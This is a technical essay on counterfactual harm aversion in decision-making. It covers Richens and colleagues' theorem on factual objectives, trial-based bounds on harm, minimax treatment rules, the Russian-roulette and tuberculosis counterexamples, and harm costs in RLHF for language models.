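Unlike the failure of expected utility, this failure does not depend on an exact tie. In the swapped world, the designer's objective would keep selecting treatment 1 until treatment 2 improved enough to save about 87 patients in a hundred. If treatment 2 saved 86, six more patients in every hundred would die under treatment 1 than under treatment 2, and treatment 1 would still kill ten who would have lived untreated. Plain expected utility would select treatment 2, so the designer's attempt to prevent harm would do worse here.

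### How much the theorem proves

Richens and colleagues write that Theorem 4 has "profound consequences" for training safe systems, because standard machine learning uses factual objectives. They describe an assistant that manages a patient's health and learns partly from clinicians, who penalise actions that do worse than standard treatment. The assistant appears safe in its training environment, but in some other environment it would choose needlessly harmful treatments, even after retraining.

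The theorem proves that such an environment exists, but it does not show how likely the assistant is to encounter it. Two drugs do not suddenly swap mechanisms, so a designer who understands their chemistry can rule out that environment. The danger is greater for a system that covers hundreds of drugs, including new ones, because nobody can set a sensible penalty for each by hand.

The theorem also holds the objective fixed. Richens and colleagues think that developers should be able to retrain a system in a new environment without adjusting its objective. A hospital that learned of the swap could move the markdown from treatment 2 to treatment 1, and maximizing its factual objective would then lead to the right choice.

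Harm-penalised utility avoids this adjustment only because it uses the causal model, which someone has to update instead. A system that kept the original model in the swapped world would calculate that treatment 1 harms nobody, and would select it. New trial data would not correct the mistake, because every group of patients would survive at the expected rate. A system unsure which world it was in would choose treatment 1, for any positive λ, whenever it assigned a higher probability to the original world, and no trial that measured only survival could change that probability.

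The harm penalty therefore has a practical advantage, though it contains no extra information. Someone who discovers how a drug works can correct the causal model once, and every decision that uses the model will change accordingly. With a factual objective, the designer has to work out how the discovery should change the scores for each decision.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that developers are unlikely to know the full causal model in complex settings. They suggest using an upper limit on harm calculated from trial data, but in this example the limit is 20 patients in a hundred for both drugs, so it cannot distinguish between them. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which also subtracts a harm penalty, assumes a value for the correlation between a patient's outcomes under two treatments. It recommends trying a range of values because the true value cannot be learned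 from data.

### Counterfactual objectives that a trial can evaluate

Theorem 4 seems to divide objectives into factual ones, which fail, and counterfactual ones, which may succeed. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) suggests a different dividing line. It considers scores that may depend on a person's outcomes under every option, and proves that a randomised trial can determine, in every environment, which policy has the better average score only if the score is additive. An additive score is a sum of terms that each depend on one potential outcome, plus a part that the decision does not affect.

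With two options, every additive score ranks policies the same way as some factual score. Suppose a doctor loses a point for each patient she treats who would have lived untreated. She would rank her policies the same way if she instead gained a point for each untreated patient who lived. The two scores differ by the number of patients who would live untreated, which her decisions do not affect.

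This need not be true with three options. Koch and Imai describe a judge who can release a defendant, release him under supervision, or detain him until trial. The judge may regret detaining someone who would have committed no crime under supervision. This regret arises only when the judge chooses detention, but it depends on what would have happened under supervision, so no score based only on what actually happens can reproduce it in every case. A trial can still measure the average regret, because researchers can see in the supervised group how often supervision is enough.

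Additive scores still rank the options the same way in the original world and the swapped one, because the rankings depend only on how often each outcome occurs under each option, and these frequencies are the same in both worlds. The proof of Theorem 4 therefore works for them too. An objective is vulnerable if trial results determine its ranking, whether or not it refers to counterfactual outcomes. The theorem does not apply to the harm penalty because the penalty depends on something that the trial does not measure.

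This also makes it hard to check that a harm-averse system has the right causal model. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical system that has learned the exact effects of a treatment on a disease that also depends on blood pressure. 60% of patients do well on the treatment and 40% do well without it. Two causal models fit these results. If patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure, one model predicts that 80% will do well on the treatment and 20% without it, while the other predicts 40% and 80%. Someone who has watched the system only in its original setting cannot tell which model it uses, and so cannot predict what it will prescribe to patients on the second drug. Bellot and colleagues prove that such observations are also not enough to establish how much harm a system expects its decisions to cause.

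### Recording the cause of death

A trial that recorded causes of death would distinguish the two worlds. In the original world, the disease causes all 20 deaths on treatment 1, and allergic reactions cause all 20 on treatment 2. In the swapped world, the causes are reversed. An objective that scores each death from an allergic reaction as −0.5 and each death from the disease as 0 selects the less harmful drug in both worlds. It is also factual, because the cause of death is part of the recorded outcome.

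Theorem 4 still applies, since it covers any outcome variable, however detailed. Suppose that two drugs each save 80 of every 100 patients and kill the other 20 through allergic reactions. The first drug has an expected harm of 0 because it kills only patients who would have died of the disease, while the second has an expected harm of 0.2 because it kills only patients who would have recovered without treatment. Records of survival and cause of death would be the same for both drugs, and would not change if the drugs exchanged these properties.

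A test that identified robust patients before treatment would supply the missing fact of whether the disease would have killed a patient anyway. If everyone who passed would recover untreated and nobody else would, a trial could measure harm exactly by counting deaths among those who passed. The more harmful drug would kill 20 of the 50 robust patients, all of whom would live without it. As with the allergy test discussed earlier, a doctor maximising expected utility would then avoid the harm without a harm penalty.

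### The investment example

Richens and colleagues use an investment example to compare harm aversion with risk aversion. Alice has invested $80, and her return follows a normal distribution with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. An AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number K from 0 to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to whatever Alice would have received, or cancel the investment and give her back her $80. The default is to leave the investment alone, and utility is the return in dollars.

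An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20. A variance-averse assistant subtracts β times the variance of the return, which gives these scores:

- multiplying by K scores 100K − 10,000βK²;
- the trade scores 110 − 10,000β;
- cancelling scores 80.

The best multiple is K = 1/(200β), which scores 1/(4β), unless this K exceeds the maximum of 20. The score is above 80 when β is below 0.003125. For larger β, the assistant cancels the investment. It never makes the trade, because either multiplying or cancelling always scores higher.

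Cancelling is strictly harmful here. It has an expected return of $80 and an expected harm of about $51, because Alice misses the gains she would often have made. The trade has an expected return of $110 and never harms her. Richens and colleagues blame the variance penalty, which counts market swings as though the assistant had caused them.

The result depends on β and on the assistant's other options. If the assistant could not multiply the investment, it would make the trade for any β below 0.003. Alice's behaviour also suggests a lower β than the one that leads to cancelling. She chose a risky return averaging $100 over keeping her $80, which a variance-averse investor would do only if β were below 0.002. An assistant with β in that range would multiply her investment by at least 2.5. That choice is not strictly harmful, because every option that does less harm has a lower expected return.

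A harm-averse assistant never cancels, but it can take enormous risks. Multiplying the investment by more than 1 harms Alice only when her return would have been negative, which happens about 16% of the time. The expected harm is about 8.33 × (K − 1) dollars, so the score is

100K − 8.33λ(K − 1)

Each increase in K adds about $13 of expected benefit for every dollar of expected harm. The assistant therefore multiplies the investment by 20 if λ is below about 11.9, and makes the trade without multiplying it if λ is higher. With a λ of 10, it would require 11 units of benefit for each unit of harm and still multiply the investment by 20. Alice would then owe about $1,050 on average in the 16% of cases where the return was negative.

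Harm aversion is therefore a poor substitute for caution about risk. It penalises only losses the assistant causes, and it gives no extra weight to large ones. If Alice is especially afraid of large losses, the designer has to include her fear in the utility function.

### A shifted dose model

Variance aversion can work well in one environment and badly in another, as Richens and colleagues try to show with their model of aripiprazole. In the original model, outcomes vary more at higher doses. A variance-averse system therefore selects less than the 19.3 mg a day that maximises the average effect, and its dose is also less harmful. Richens and colleagues then add a term to the equation for a patient's improvement:

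η · (10 − 0.5a)

Here a is the dose and η is a random factor with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Untreated patients now differ widely, and the drug makes their outcomes more alike. The average effect of each dose stays the same, but the variance is now smallest at about 16.7 mg. A variance-averse system selects a dose between 16.7 and 19.3 mg, depending on β.

Richens and colleagues state that, for every positive β, this dose has a smaller average effect and more expected harm than 19.3 mg, so it is strictly harmful. Whether they are right about the harm depends on how the new factor η relates to the variation already in the model. The table gives results for both possibilities, calculated from the published parameters.

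| Dose | Average improvement | Expected harm if one factor drives all the variation | Expected harm if η is a separate factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7 mg | 10.25 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| 19.3 mg | 10.40 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

If a single factor causes all the variation, patients who do better than average untreated also do better than average on the drug. Richens and colleagues make this assumption in their general formula for expected harm, and under it the lower dose is more harmful, as they say. The more natural reading of the equation is that η is independent of the other factors. In that case the lower dose is less harmful, and the variance-averse choice is not strictly harmful. Both readings predict the same spread of symptom scores at every dose, so a trial could not show which is correct.

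### Reward and cost models for language models

Developers can train a language model with a reward model, which scores replies by what human raters prefer. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a separate cost model for harmfulness and limits the average cost. Both models take the prompt and the reply as inputs, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that training then uses the reward minus λ times the cost as a new reward. This resembles harm-penalised utility, but it is a factual objective because the cost does not depend on what would have happened to the user after a different reply. Later methods mainly change how developers enforce the limit. The high-confidence method aims to ensure with high probability that the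 trained model meets it, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off during text generation, without retraining. If harm means leaving users worse off than a default reply would have, Theorem 4 implies that no fixed score of this kind can avoid strictly harmful replies in every environment. It does not imply that such replies are common or that cost models are useless. Raters can consider what would otherwise have happened when they label familiar cases, and developers may want to forbid some replies whatever the alternative. A counterfactual cost would also require a causal model of how each user would have responded to a different reply.

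## Whether expected harm can be estimated from data

To apply a harm penalty, a designer needs to estimate how many people an action would leave worse off than the default, and by how much. A randomised trial can give only a range for these quantities, however many patients take part. Statisticians have worked out how wide the range is, what narrows it, and how to choose a treatment when it stays wide.

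### The range that a trial allows

A trial assigns patients to groups at random, so with enough patients, each group's survival rate equals the rate the whole population would have under that group's option. But no patient is in both groups, so the trial does not show how many would survive under both options.

Let p_0 be the share of patients who would live untreated and p_a the share who would live on treatment a. As before, B is the share whom the treatment saves and H the share whom it harms. Everyone in H would live untreated, so H cannot exceed p_0. Everyone in H would die on the treatment, so H cannot exceed 1 − p_a either. The lower limit comes from the earlier result that p_a − p_0 = B − H. Since B cannot be negative, H must be at least p_0 − p_a. Together, these limits give

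max{0, p_0 − p_a} ≤ H ≤ min{p_0, 1 − p_a}

Statisticians call these the Fréchet bounds. For every value of H between them, some possible population would produce the same trial results, so a larger trial cannot narrow the range.

Both drugs in the two-treatment example have p_0 = 0.5 and p_a = 0.8. The lower limit on the probability of harm is max{0, −0.3} = 0 and the upper limit is min{0.5, 0.2} = 0.2, so either drug could harm between 0 and 20 patients in a hundred.

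This uncertainty can change the decision. Giving either drug instead of no treatment changes harm-penalised utility by 0.3 − λH, so the drug is better for every λ if H is 0, but only for λ below 1.5 if H is 0.2. The limit of 3 calculated earlier for treatment 2 depends on the assumption that the allergy is independent of robustness. A hospital with a λ of 2 should therefore give treatment 2 if that assumption is correct, but withhold it in the worst case consistent with the trial data.

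The range matters less for very effective drugs. If a drug saved 99 patients in 100, it could harm at most one. Even in that worst case, it would be better than no treatment for any λ below 49.

### Narrowing the range with patient records

Trials usually record facts about each patient, such as age and medical history, and these can narrow the range. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calculates the bounds separately for people with the same recorded characteristics and then averages them. In the invented example below, a trait that doctors can observe divides 100 patients into two equal groups, and the overall survival rates are the same as before.

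| | Group A (50 patients) | Group B (50 patients) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive untreated | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Survive on the drug | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Fewest patients the drug could harm | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Most patients the drug could harm | 10 | 5 | 15 |

Knowing the trait narrows the range from 0–20 patients to 5–15. The lower limit is now above zero because the drug reduces survival in group A, which is not visible in the overall figures.

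The same information lets doctors avoid some of the harm. If they treated only group B, 85 patients would survive instead of 80, and the drug would harm at most five patients and possibly none. Trial data can prove that treating everyone harms some people. Kallus proves that the data can never establish this for the best policy based on the same records, which gives each recorded group the option that is better for it on average.

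Records rarely narrow the range of possible harm to a single number, because the outcome under at least one of the two options would have to be certain from the records for almost everyone whose treatment would change. In a simulation with seven characteristics, Kallus found that the range was 0 to 50% when the characteristics predicted nothing and shrank to a single value, 25%, as they became fully predictive.

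He also applied the method to a French experiment that gave unemployed people standard benefits, public job counselling or private job counselling, and measured whether they found work within six months. Public counselling did slightly better than private on average, so a policymaker might switch everyone to it. Adding personal records to the analysis raised the lower limit on the share harmed by the switch from zero to above zero, even after allowing for sampling error. This means that some people would have found work with private counselling but not with public counselling. But the records were not very informative and narrowed the range only somewhat.

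A search through many subgroups will by chance find some that seem to do badly. To guard against this, Kallus fits his statistical models on one part of the data and evaluates them on the rest. In a trial where researchers know each person's chance of receiving each option, errors in these models tend to make the estimated range too wide rather than make it miss the true figure.

Even a narrow range does not show who is harmed. Kallus suggests looking first at groups that do worse on average after the change. He also warns that the range applies only to the population studied, so a trial that excludes frail patients may provide little evidence about harm to them.

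### Assumptions about the same person's two outcomes

Researchers can narrow the range further by assuming something about how a person's outcomes under different treatments are related. The strongest common assumption is monotonicity, which here means that the drug never kills anyone who would have lived without it. Monotonicity is useful for estimating benefit, because B then equals p_a − p_0, but it can't help estimate harm because it assumes that H is zero.

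A trial can disprove monotonicity but cannot confirm it. The results for group A would disprove it, because the drug reduces survival there. In the two-treatment example, the trial results for both drugs are consistent with monotonicity, even though treatment 2 kills ten in every hundred patients who take it, all of whom would have lived without it.

A weaker assumption is that the two outcomes are positively correlated, so patients who would live untreated are at least as likely as others to live on the drug. At most 20% of the 50 patients who would live untreated could then die on it, which lowers the upper limit from 20 patients to 10. In the worst case, either drug would now be better than no treatment if λ is below 3. When outcomes have many levels, researchers can assume a positive rank correlation, meaning that patients who would do better than most without the drug also tend to do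 better than most with it.

Positive correlation is plausible when general health affects both outcomes, because frail patients are then more likely to die either way. This assumption would fail if the strong immune response that defeats the disease also caused the allergic reaction. Patients with strong immune responses would then be more likely than others to die on treatment 2, and the harm could exceed ten in a hundred.

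Assuming independence gives a single estimate of harm, but the decision can depend on that estimate. Koch and colleagues imagine a judge who must either release arrested people or impose cash bail. Five sixths of these people would avoid a new arrest before trial if released, and six sevenths would if given bail. If each person's outcome under release is independent of their outcome under bail, bail prevents a new arrest for 14% of people and causes one for 12%. A judge with a λ of 1, who requires two arrests prevented for each one caused, would choose release. Without the independence assumption, bail could cause new arrests for anywhere between 0 and 14% of people. The same judge should impose bail if the true figure is below about 2.4%.

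Sawant and Stensrud object that such assumptions are untestable in principle, because they concern a person's outcomes under two treatments, only one of which that person can receive. The objection is strongest when the outcome is death. With a chronic illness, doctors can give a patient the drug and a placebo in turn, although they must assume that the illness would otherwise have been the same in both periods. Knowledge of how a drug works can also make an assumption more or less credible. A designer who relies on such an assumption should at least check whether the recommended treatment changes when it is relaxed.

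### Outcomes with more than two levels

When patients either live or die, a trial can prove harm only if survival falls in some recorded group. This does not hold when there are more than two possible outcomes. Sawant and Stensrud imagine a trial of antibiotics for latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease. Without treatment, one sixth of patients die within a year and the rest still have the latent infection. With strong antibiotics, half are cured but have side effects, and half develop a highly drug-resistant infection, which is ranked as better than death but worse than latent infection.

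A patient who develops a resistant infection on the antibiotics is worse off if they would have had a latent infection without treatment. Half of all patients develop resistance on the antibiotics, and at most one sixth of all patients would have died without treatment, so the antibiotics harm at least one third of patients. They harm at most half, because the other half are cured.

The trial proves this harm even though the antibiotics prevent every death. The harm doesn't show up in average utility. If death scores 1 and each higher rank scores one more point, the average is 3.5 with or without the antibiotics. Each harmed patient loses two points, so expected harm is between two thirds of a point and one point. Expected benefit equals expected harm because the average doesn't change.

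Kallus gives general bounds for numerical outcomes. Choose any cut-off y and subtract the share of people who would score y or less without treatment from the share who would score below y with it. If the result is positive, at least that share of people must be worse off with treatment. The tightest limits come from trying every cut-off:

H ≥ max_y {P(Y_a < y) − P(Y_0 ≤ y)}

H ≤ 1 + min_y {P(Y_a < y) − P(Y_0 ≤ y)}

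For continuous outcomes, these limits can be far apart. For example, the peak dose of aripiprazole improves symptoms by 10.4 points on average. If scores with and without the drug both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 25 points, the share of patients the drug makes worse could be anywhere from 0 to 84%. The upper limit is possible if most patients do somewhat worse and the rest do much better.

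Expected harm could be anywhere from 0 to about 15.2 points. It is highest if the patients who would do best without the drug do worst on it, in which case about 42% of patients are worse off. The worst case for a system that limits the number of people harmed is therefore different from the worst case for one that penalises their total loss.

When there are only two possible outcomes, the average effect shows whether a treatment saves more people than it harms. The average can mislead when there are more than two, because a few large gains can outweigh many small losses. Sawant and Stensrud, citing work by Fava, de Aguas and others, warn that researchers often cannot tell from data whether such a treatment benefits more people than it harms without making untestable assumptions.

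### Choosing a treatment when harm is uncertain

A cautious doctor could plan for the worst value in the range. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, develop this idea for outcomes with two possible values. They assign a gain to each patient the treatment saves and a larger loss, 1 + λ times the gain, to each patient it harms. For each possible policy, they calculate the most it could lose relative to a chosen alternative, given the range for H. The minimax policy is the one for which this maximum is smallest.

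Suppose the alternative is to treat nobody. Let τ be the average effect p_a − p_0 and U the upper limit on H. If treatment costs nothing and τ is positive, the minimax policy is to treat when

τ ≥ λ · U

For either drug in the two-treatment example, this means treating when λ is at most 1.5. The rule guarantees that the policy scores no worse than leaving everyone untreated, but it can be very cautious. In an illustration by Ben-Michael and colleagues, it withholds treatment from many patients whom a doctor with the same λ would treat if the doctor knew the true value of H.

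That doctor's policy can serve as the alternative instead, and the maximum loss is then called regret. Treating has the greatest regret, λU − τ, when harm is at its highest. Not treating has the greatest regret, τ, when the treatment harms nobody. The minimax policy is therefore to treat when

2τ ≥ λ · U

This raises the limit on λ from 1.5 to 3. It has the same effect as assuming that harm is halfway between its lower and upper limits.

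If the alternative is to treat everyone, the minimax policy for any λ ≥ 0 is to treat whenever the average effect is positive. Treating loses nothing compared with this alternative, while withholding treatment could lose up to τ.

| Alternative policy | When to give either drug instead of no treatment |
|---|---|
| Treat nobody | λ at most 1.5 |
| Best policy if H were known | λ at most 3 |
| Treat everyone | any λ of zero or more |

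A hospital with a λ of 2 would therefore withhold the drug under the first rule and give it under the other two. All three rules measure harm against no treatment, so the choice of alternative is separate from the choice of default. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that either treating everyone or treating nobody may be the current standard of care, which would be a reason to use that policy as the alternative.

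The formulas cover only policies that make a definite choice for each type of patient. Randomising can reduce the maximum regret. With a λ of 4, for example, the second rule would treat no one, for a maximum regret of 0.3. Treating a randomly chosen three eighths of patients would lower it to about 0.19. But a doctor might struggle to explain to a patient why chance decided who got the drug.

The worst-case loss depends only on survival rates, so software can learn a minimax policy from trial records. To minimise regret, the software first has to predict, for each type of patient, whether treatment raises survival and whether more patients would live under both options than die under both. These predictions determine which formula for the bounds applies.

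Ben-Michael and colleagues tried the method on right heart catheterisation, an invasive diagnostic procedure. They used patients' clinical characteristics to learn rules for when to perform it, and varied how much more weight they gave to causing a death than to failing to prevent one. The recommendations changed substantially with this weight and with the alternative policy. Rules with a lower worst-case share of patients harmed had a higher worst-case share of patients whom doctors failed to save. Hospitals can therefore use the method with real records, but the data alone don't determine which patients should have the procedure.

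Minimax rules do not help a doctor choose between the two drugs in the main example, because both drugs have the same survival rate and the same range for H. The rules offer a way to be cautious about harm in general, but they cannot reproduce the preference for treatment 1 that motivated the harm penalty.

### Scores that a trial can determine exactly

Another option is to use an additive score, since a trial can always rank policies by such scores and, as Koch and Imai proved, by no others. For a choice between K + 1 actions, an additive score has the form

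u(a; y_0, …, y_K) = w_0(a, y_0) + … + w_K(a, y_K) + v(y_0, …, y_K)

Researchers can estimate the average of each w from one group in the trial, and v cancels when they compare policies because it is the same for every action.

The harm penalty does not have this form. If survival scores 1 and death scores 0, harm-penalised utility is

y_a − λ · y_0 · (1 − y_a) = y_a − λ · y_0 + λ · y_0 · y_a

The final product equals 1 only for a patient who would live both with and without treatment, so its average is the share of such patients. That share cannot be measured in any group in a trial. The product cannot be part of v either, because it appears in the score for treatment but not in the score for the default. The product disappears only when λ is zero.

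A similar score is additive. Suppose treatment 2 is so gruelling that doctors want to avoid giving it to anyone who would recover without treatment. They could score it as y_2 − r · y_0, where r is the penalty for giving it to such a patient, and score treatment 1 and no treatment by survival alone. Suppose r is 0.2, treatment 1 saves 80 patients in 100, and treatment 2 saves 85.

| | Half would live untreated | One in ten would live untreated |
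|---|---|---|
| Score for treatment 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Score for treatment 2 | 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75 | 0.85 − 0.02 = 0.83 |
| Better drug | treatment 1 | treatment 2 |

A factual score would rank the two drugs the same way in both columns, because their survival rates do not change. The additive score can also take into account how many patients need treatment. This advantage would disappear if treatment 1 were unavailable, because with two options every additive score ranks policies the same way as some factual score.

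This penalty discourages unnecessary treatment, which reduces the number of people the drug could harm, because the drug can harm only people who would live without it. But the penalty is the same for a robust patient who survives treatment 2 as for one who dies of an allergic reaction. To penalise only the fatal reaction, a designer still needs the joint distribution.

### How much harm an AI system expects to cause

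If an AI system relies on a causal model, that model implies an estimate of the harm each action would cause, which may differ from the true harm. An observer cannot determine this estimate exactly from the system's decisions and their results, but Bellot and colleagues show that it must lie within a range. They call the estimate a belief, but make no claim about how the system works internally.

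If a system is grounded and utility is either 0 or 1, the system's expected harm must lie within the Fréchet bounds, with the observed success rates as p_0 and p_a. A system is grounded if its model correctly predicts the results of each action in the environment where people observe it. This assumption may be reasonable for a system that has learned by trying actions there.

The formula printed in the paper gives a different range, from max{0, p_a + p_0 − 1} to min{p_a, p_0}, which bounds the share of people who would do well under both actions. If everyone survived with or without a drug, this formula would imply that the drug harmed everyone. The paper's own definition of harm leads to the Fréchet bounds instead.

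For a grounded system that prescribes treatment 2, the range is again 0 to 20%. The lower limit is above zero only if an action succeeds less often than the default. A system that maximises success would not choose such an action when the default was available, so its choices in that environment could never prove that it expected to cause harm.

The upper limit can be more useful. If an action succeeds 99% of the time, a grounded system must expect it to harm at most 1% of people. Bellot and colleagues also examine fairness, measured by how much a system expects a person's result would change if that person belonged to a different group, such as a different sex. The range for this figure has a width of 1 whatever the system does, so observers can never conclude that the system is close to fair by this measure.

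A system's predictions may be only approximately correct, which widens the ranges. If each predicted survival rate could be off by five percentage points, the upper limit on the expected harm from treatment 2 would rise from 20% to 25%.

Observers could learn more from the choices of a system they knew was harm-averse. If a grounded system with a λ of 4 chose treatment 2 over no treatment, it would have to expect harm of at most 7.5%, because the harm penalty, four times the expected harm, could not exceed the 0.3 gain in survival. An observer who didn't know λ could not tell whether the system expected little harm or gave little weight to harm.

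## Whether harm-averse choices are consistent

Critics argue that the harm penalty could produce choices that make no sense even if a designer knew the joint distribution of potential outcomes and could calculate expected harm exactly. In one of their examples, a person prefers the larger of two chances of death. In another, a hospital prefers treatment A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Russian roulette

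In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025) imagine someone who has to play Russian roulette with one of two revolvers, one with six chambers and the other with seven. Each holds one bullet, and the player spins the cylinder before firing, so the chance of death is 1/6 with the first gun and 1/7 with the second. Anyone who wants to live should choose the seven-chamber gun.

Gelman and Mikhaeil then score the choice as a doctor might if he thinks killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. The six-chamber gun stands for standard care, and the seven-chamber gun stands for the new treatment. A player who lives when the other gun would have killed him scores 1 if he fired the six-chamber gun and 1/2 if he fired the seven-chamber gun. All other results score 0. If the guns fire independently, the players fall into four groups.

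| Players per 42 | Six-chamber gun | Seven-chamber gun |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | lives | lives |
| 5 | lives | dies |
| 6 | dies | lives |
| 1 | dies | dies |
| **Survivors** | **35** | **36** |

The average score is ½ × 6/42 = 3/42 for the seven-chamber gun and 5/42 for the six-chamber gun. The seven-chamber gun scores 1/21 lower, so the player should choose the six-chamber gun, which is more likely to kill him.

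The harm penalty gives the same answer. With the six-chamber gun as the default, the seven-chamber gun has an expected benefit of 6/42 and an expected harm of 5/42. The player refuses the safer gun whenever 6 is less than 5 × (1 + λ), which is true for any λ above 0.2. Gelman and Mikhaeil's scoring corresponds to a λ of 1, well above this threshold.

Supporters of harm aversion already accept that it can lead to more deaths. The roulette example is more troubling because their reason for accepting those deaths doesn't apply. In medicine, the disease causes the deaths under the default, while the doctor's drug causes the others. In roulette, a bullet causes every death, and nobody thinks of firing the six-chamber gun as leaving things alone.

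Everything therefore depends on which gun is the default. If it is the seven-chamber gun, the other gun has more expected harm than benefit, and no harm-averse player would switch to it. Suppose instead that neither gun is the default, and each incurs a penalty for the deaths that the other would have prevented. The scores are then

- six-chamber gun: (35 − 6λ)/42
- seven-chamber gun: (36 − 5λ)/42

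and the safer gun wins for every λ of zero or more. This is true of any two actions. By the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the two penalties differ by λ times the difference in expected utility, so they can only reinforce the ranking by expected utility. A harm penalty can change the choice between two actions only if it treats one of them differently from the other.

### Whether the two guns would kill the same people

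The threshold of 0.2 also assumes that the guns fire independently. Suppose one spin of a pointer on a dial decided what either gun would do. The six-chamber gun would kill if the pointer stopped within the first 60 degrees, and the seven-chamber gun would kill if it stopped within the first 51 or so. The chances of death would still be 1/6 and 1/7, but the safer gun would kill only people whom the riskier one would also have killed. Its expected harm would therefore be zero, and no λ would make a player refuse it.

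At the other extreme, every player who would die with one gun would survive with the other. The safer gun then has an expected harm of 6/42, and a player with any λ above 1/6 refuses it. In every version, one fewer player in 42 dies with the safer gun. The player has no reason to care whether the guns are linked, since his chance of dying with each gun is the same either way, but if he penalises harm, his choice can depend on it.

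An earlier exchange on Gelman's blog, *a counterexample to the potential outcomes model for causal inference* (2021), raised a similar problem. Vickers imagined that everyone tosses two coins and is executed if either lands heads. Taking away one coin lowers the risk of death from 75% to 50%. He argued that this does not divide people into hidden types who would or would not respond to removing a coin. If we still assign potential outcomes, we must decide whether the remaining coin would have landed the same way with both coins in play. If so, removing a coin kills nobody who would have lived. If the tosses are independent, it saves three people in eight and kills one in eight, so a system with a λ above 2 would make everyone keep both coins.

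Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, defends independence in one kind of case. When a causal model includes every real factor that affects the outcome and some chance remains, nothing is left that could connect a person's outcomes under different actions, so we should treat those outcomes as independent. Two truly random guns fit this description, which supports Gelman and Mikhaeil's calculation, but the dial does not, because the pointer is a real factor that affects both outcomes. Beckers accepts that researchers can seldom establish that a model is complete in this sense, and suggests that the best candidates are systems people have built, such as computer programs; patients are much less promising.

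### The same numbers in a courtroom

Koch and colleagues accept the arithmetic but deny that it discredits counterfactual scores. They chose the figures in their judge example, described earlier, to match the roulette example, with release replacing the six-chamber gun and cash bail replacing the seven-chamber gun. They think the judge can reasonably choose release, even though bail would lead to slightly fewer arrests, because a judge may care more about harm from coercive state action than about the crimes it prevents.

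They add that ordinary utilities can give equally silly advice in the wrong setting. If a designer subtracted a cost of more than 1/42 from the seven-chamber gun's score, the six-chamber gun would score higher. Subtracting a cost makes sense for an expensive treatment but not for a choice between two guns, and nobody concludes from this that costs have no place in decision theory.

The comparison with costs also suggests a weakness in the bail example. Bail burdens everyone who has to pay it or wait in jail, including people whom it keeps from being arrested again. A judge with a factual objective could count that burden as an ordinary cost and choose release whenever the burden outweighed 1/42 of an arrest per person. The example would support counterfactual harm more clearly if the judge had no objection to bail itself and minded only the new arrests it caused.

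Koch and colleagues had earlier used the example of a doctor who prefers standard care for fear of doing harm. In *The Application Matters*, Mikhaeil quotes that version of the example and replies that statisticians need to study medical practice before they appeal to its ethics. He argues that counterfactual losses cannot solve the problem that "first, do no harm" is meant to address.

### Three treatments for tuberculosis

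Preferring the riskier gun may be unwise, but it isn't contradictory. Sawant and Stensrud object instead that a rule for avoiding harm can rank three treatments in a circle. They extend the tuberculosis example with a second trial, in which weak antibiotics cause no side effects but usually leave the patient with a resistant infection. The table lists the outcomes from worst to best.

| Outcome | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
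|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Death within a year | 1/6 | – | – |
| 2. Infection resistant to strong antibiotics | – | 1/2 | – |
| 3. Infection resistant to weak antibiotics | – | – | 5/6 |
| 4. Latent infection | 5/6 | – | – |
| 5. Cured, with side effects | – | 1/2 | – |
| 6. Cured, without side effects | – | – | 1/6 |

Their rule is to adopt a new treatment if at least as many patients would do better on it as would do worse. The earlier calculation showed that strong antibiotics would leave between a third and half of patients worse off than they would be without treatment. Everyone else would be better off, because no patient could have the same outcome with and without the antibiotics. The same reasoning gives a range for each of the other changes.

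| Change | Share better off | Share worse off |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment to strong antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| Strong to weak antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics to no treatment | 2/3 to 5/6 | 1/6 to 1/3 |

Under the rule, the hospital accepts all three changes, whatever the joint distribution, and ends up where it started. If it paid a fee for each change, it would lose money every time it completed the cycle. Economists call this a money pump and treat it as a sign of irrational preferences.

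Better data would not remove the problem. Sawant and Stensrud describe a population in which healthier patients tend to do better on every option. Their printed figures contain a slip that makes weak antibiotics cure too many people, but after correcting it, six typical patients look like this:

| Patients in six | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | latent (4) | cured, side effects (5) | cured (6) |
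| 2 | latent (4) | cured, side effects (5) | resistant (3) |
| 2 | latent (4) | resistant (2) | resistant (3) |
| 1 | death (1) | resistant (2) | resistant (3) |

Here each change in the circle helps four patients and harms two. A doctor who followed the rule would still go round the circle if she knew this joint distribution exactly but didn't know which patient was which.

Extra weight on harm stops this circle. If a change must help at least 1 + λ people for each person it harms, the rule allows no change in this population once λ is above 1. But a longer list of treatments can create a circle again. For example, there could be six treatments and six equally common types of patient, where each change to the next treatment on the list moves five types up one rank and drops the sixth from the best outcome to the worst. Moving from the last treatment back to the first does the same. Every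 change helps five people for each one it harms, so a rule with a λ of 4 allows them all. In general, a rule with any λ up to n − 2 allows every change in a circle of n such treatments.

### The choice of utility scale

Sawant and Stensrud recommend ranking treatments by expected utility, which cannot produce a circular ranking once the utilities are fixed. They concede that the ranking depends on those utilities. The table shows average utility on three scales, all of which put the six outcomes in the same order.

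| Utilities, from worst outcome to best | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
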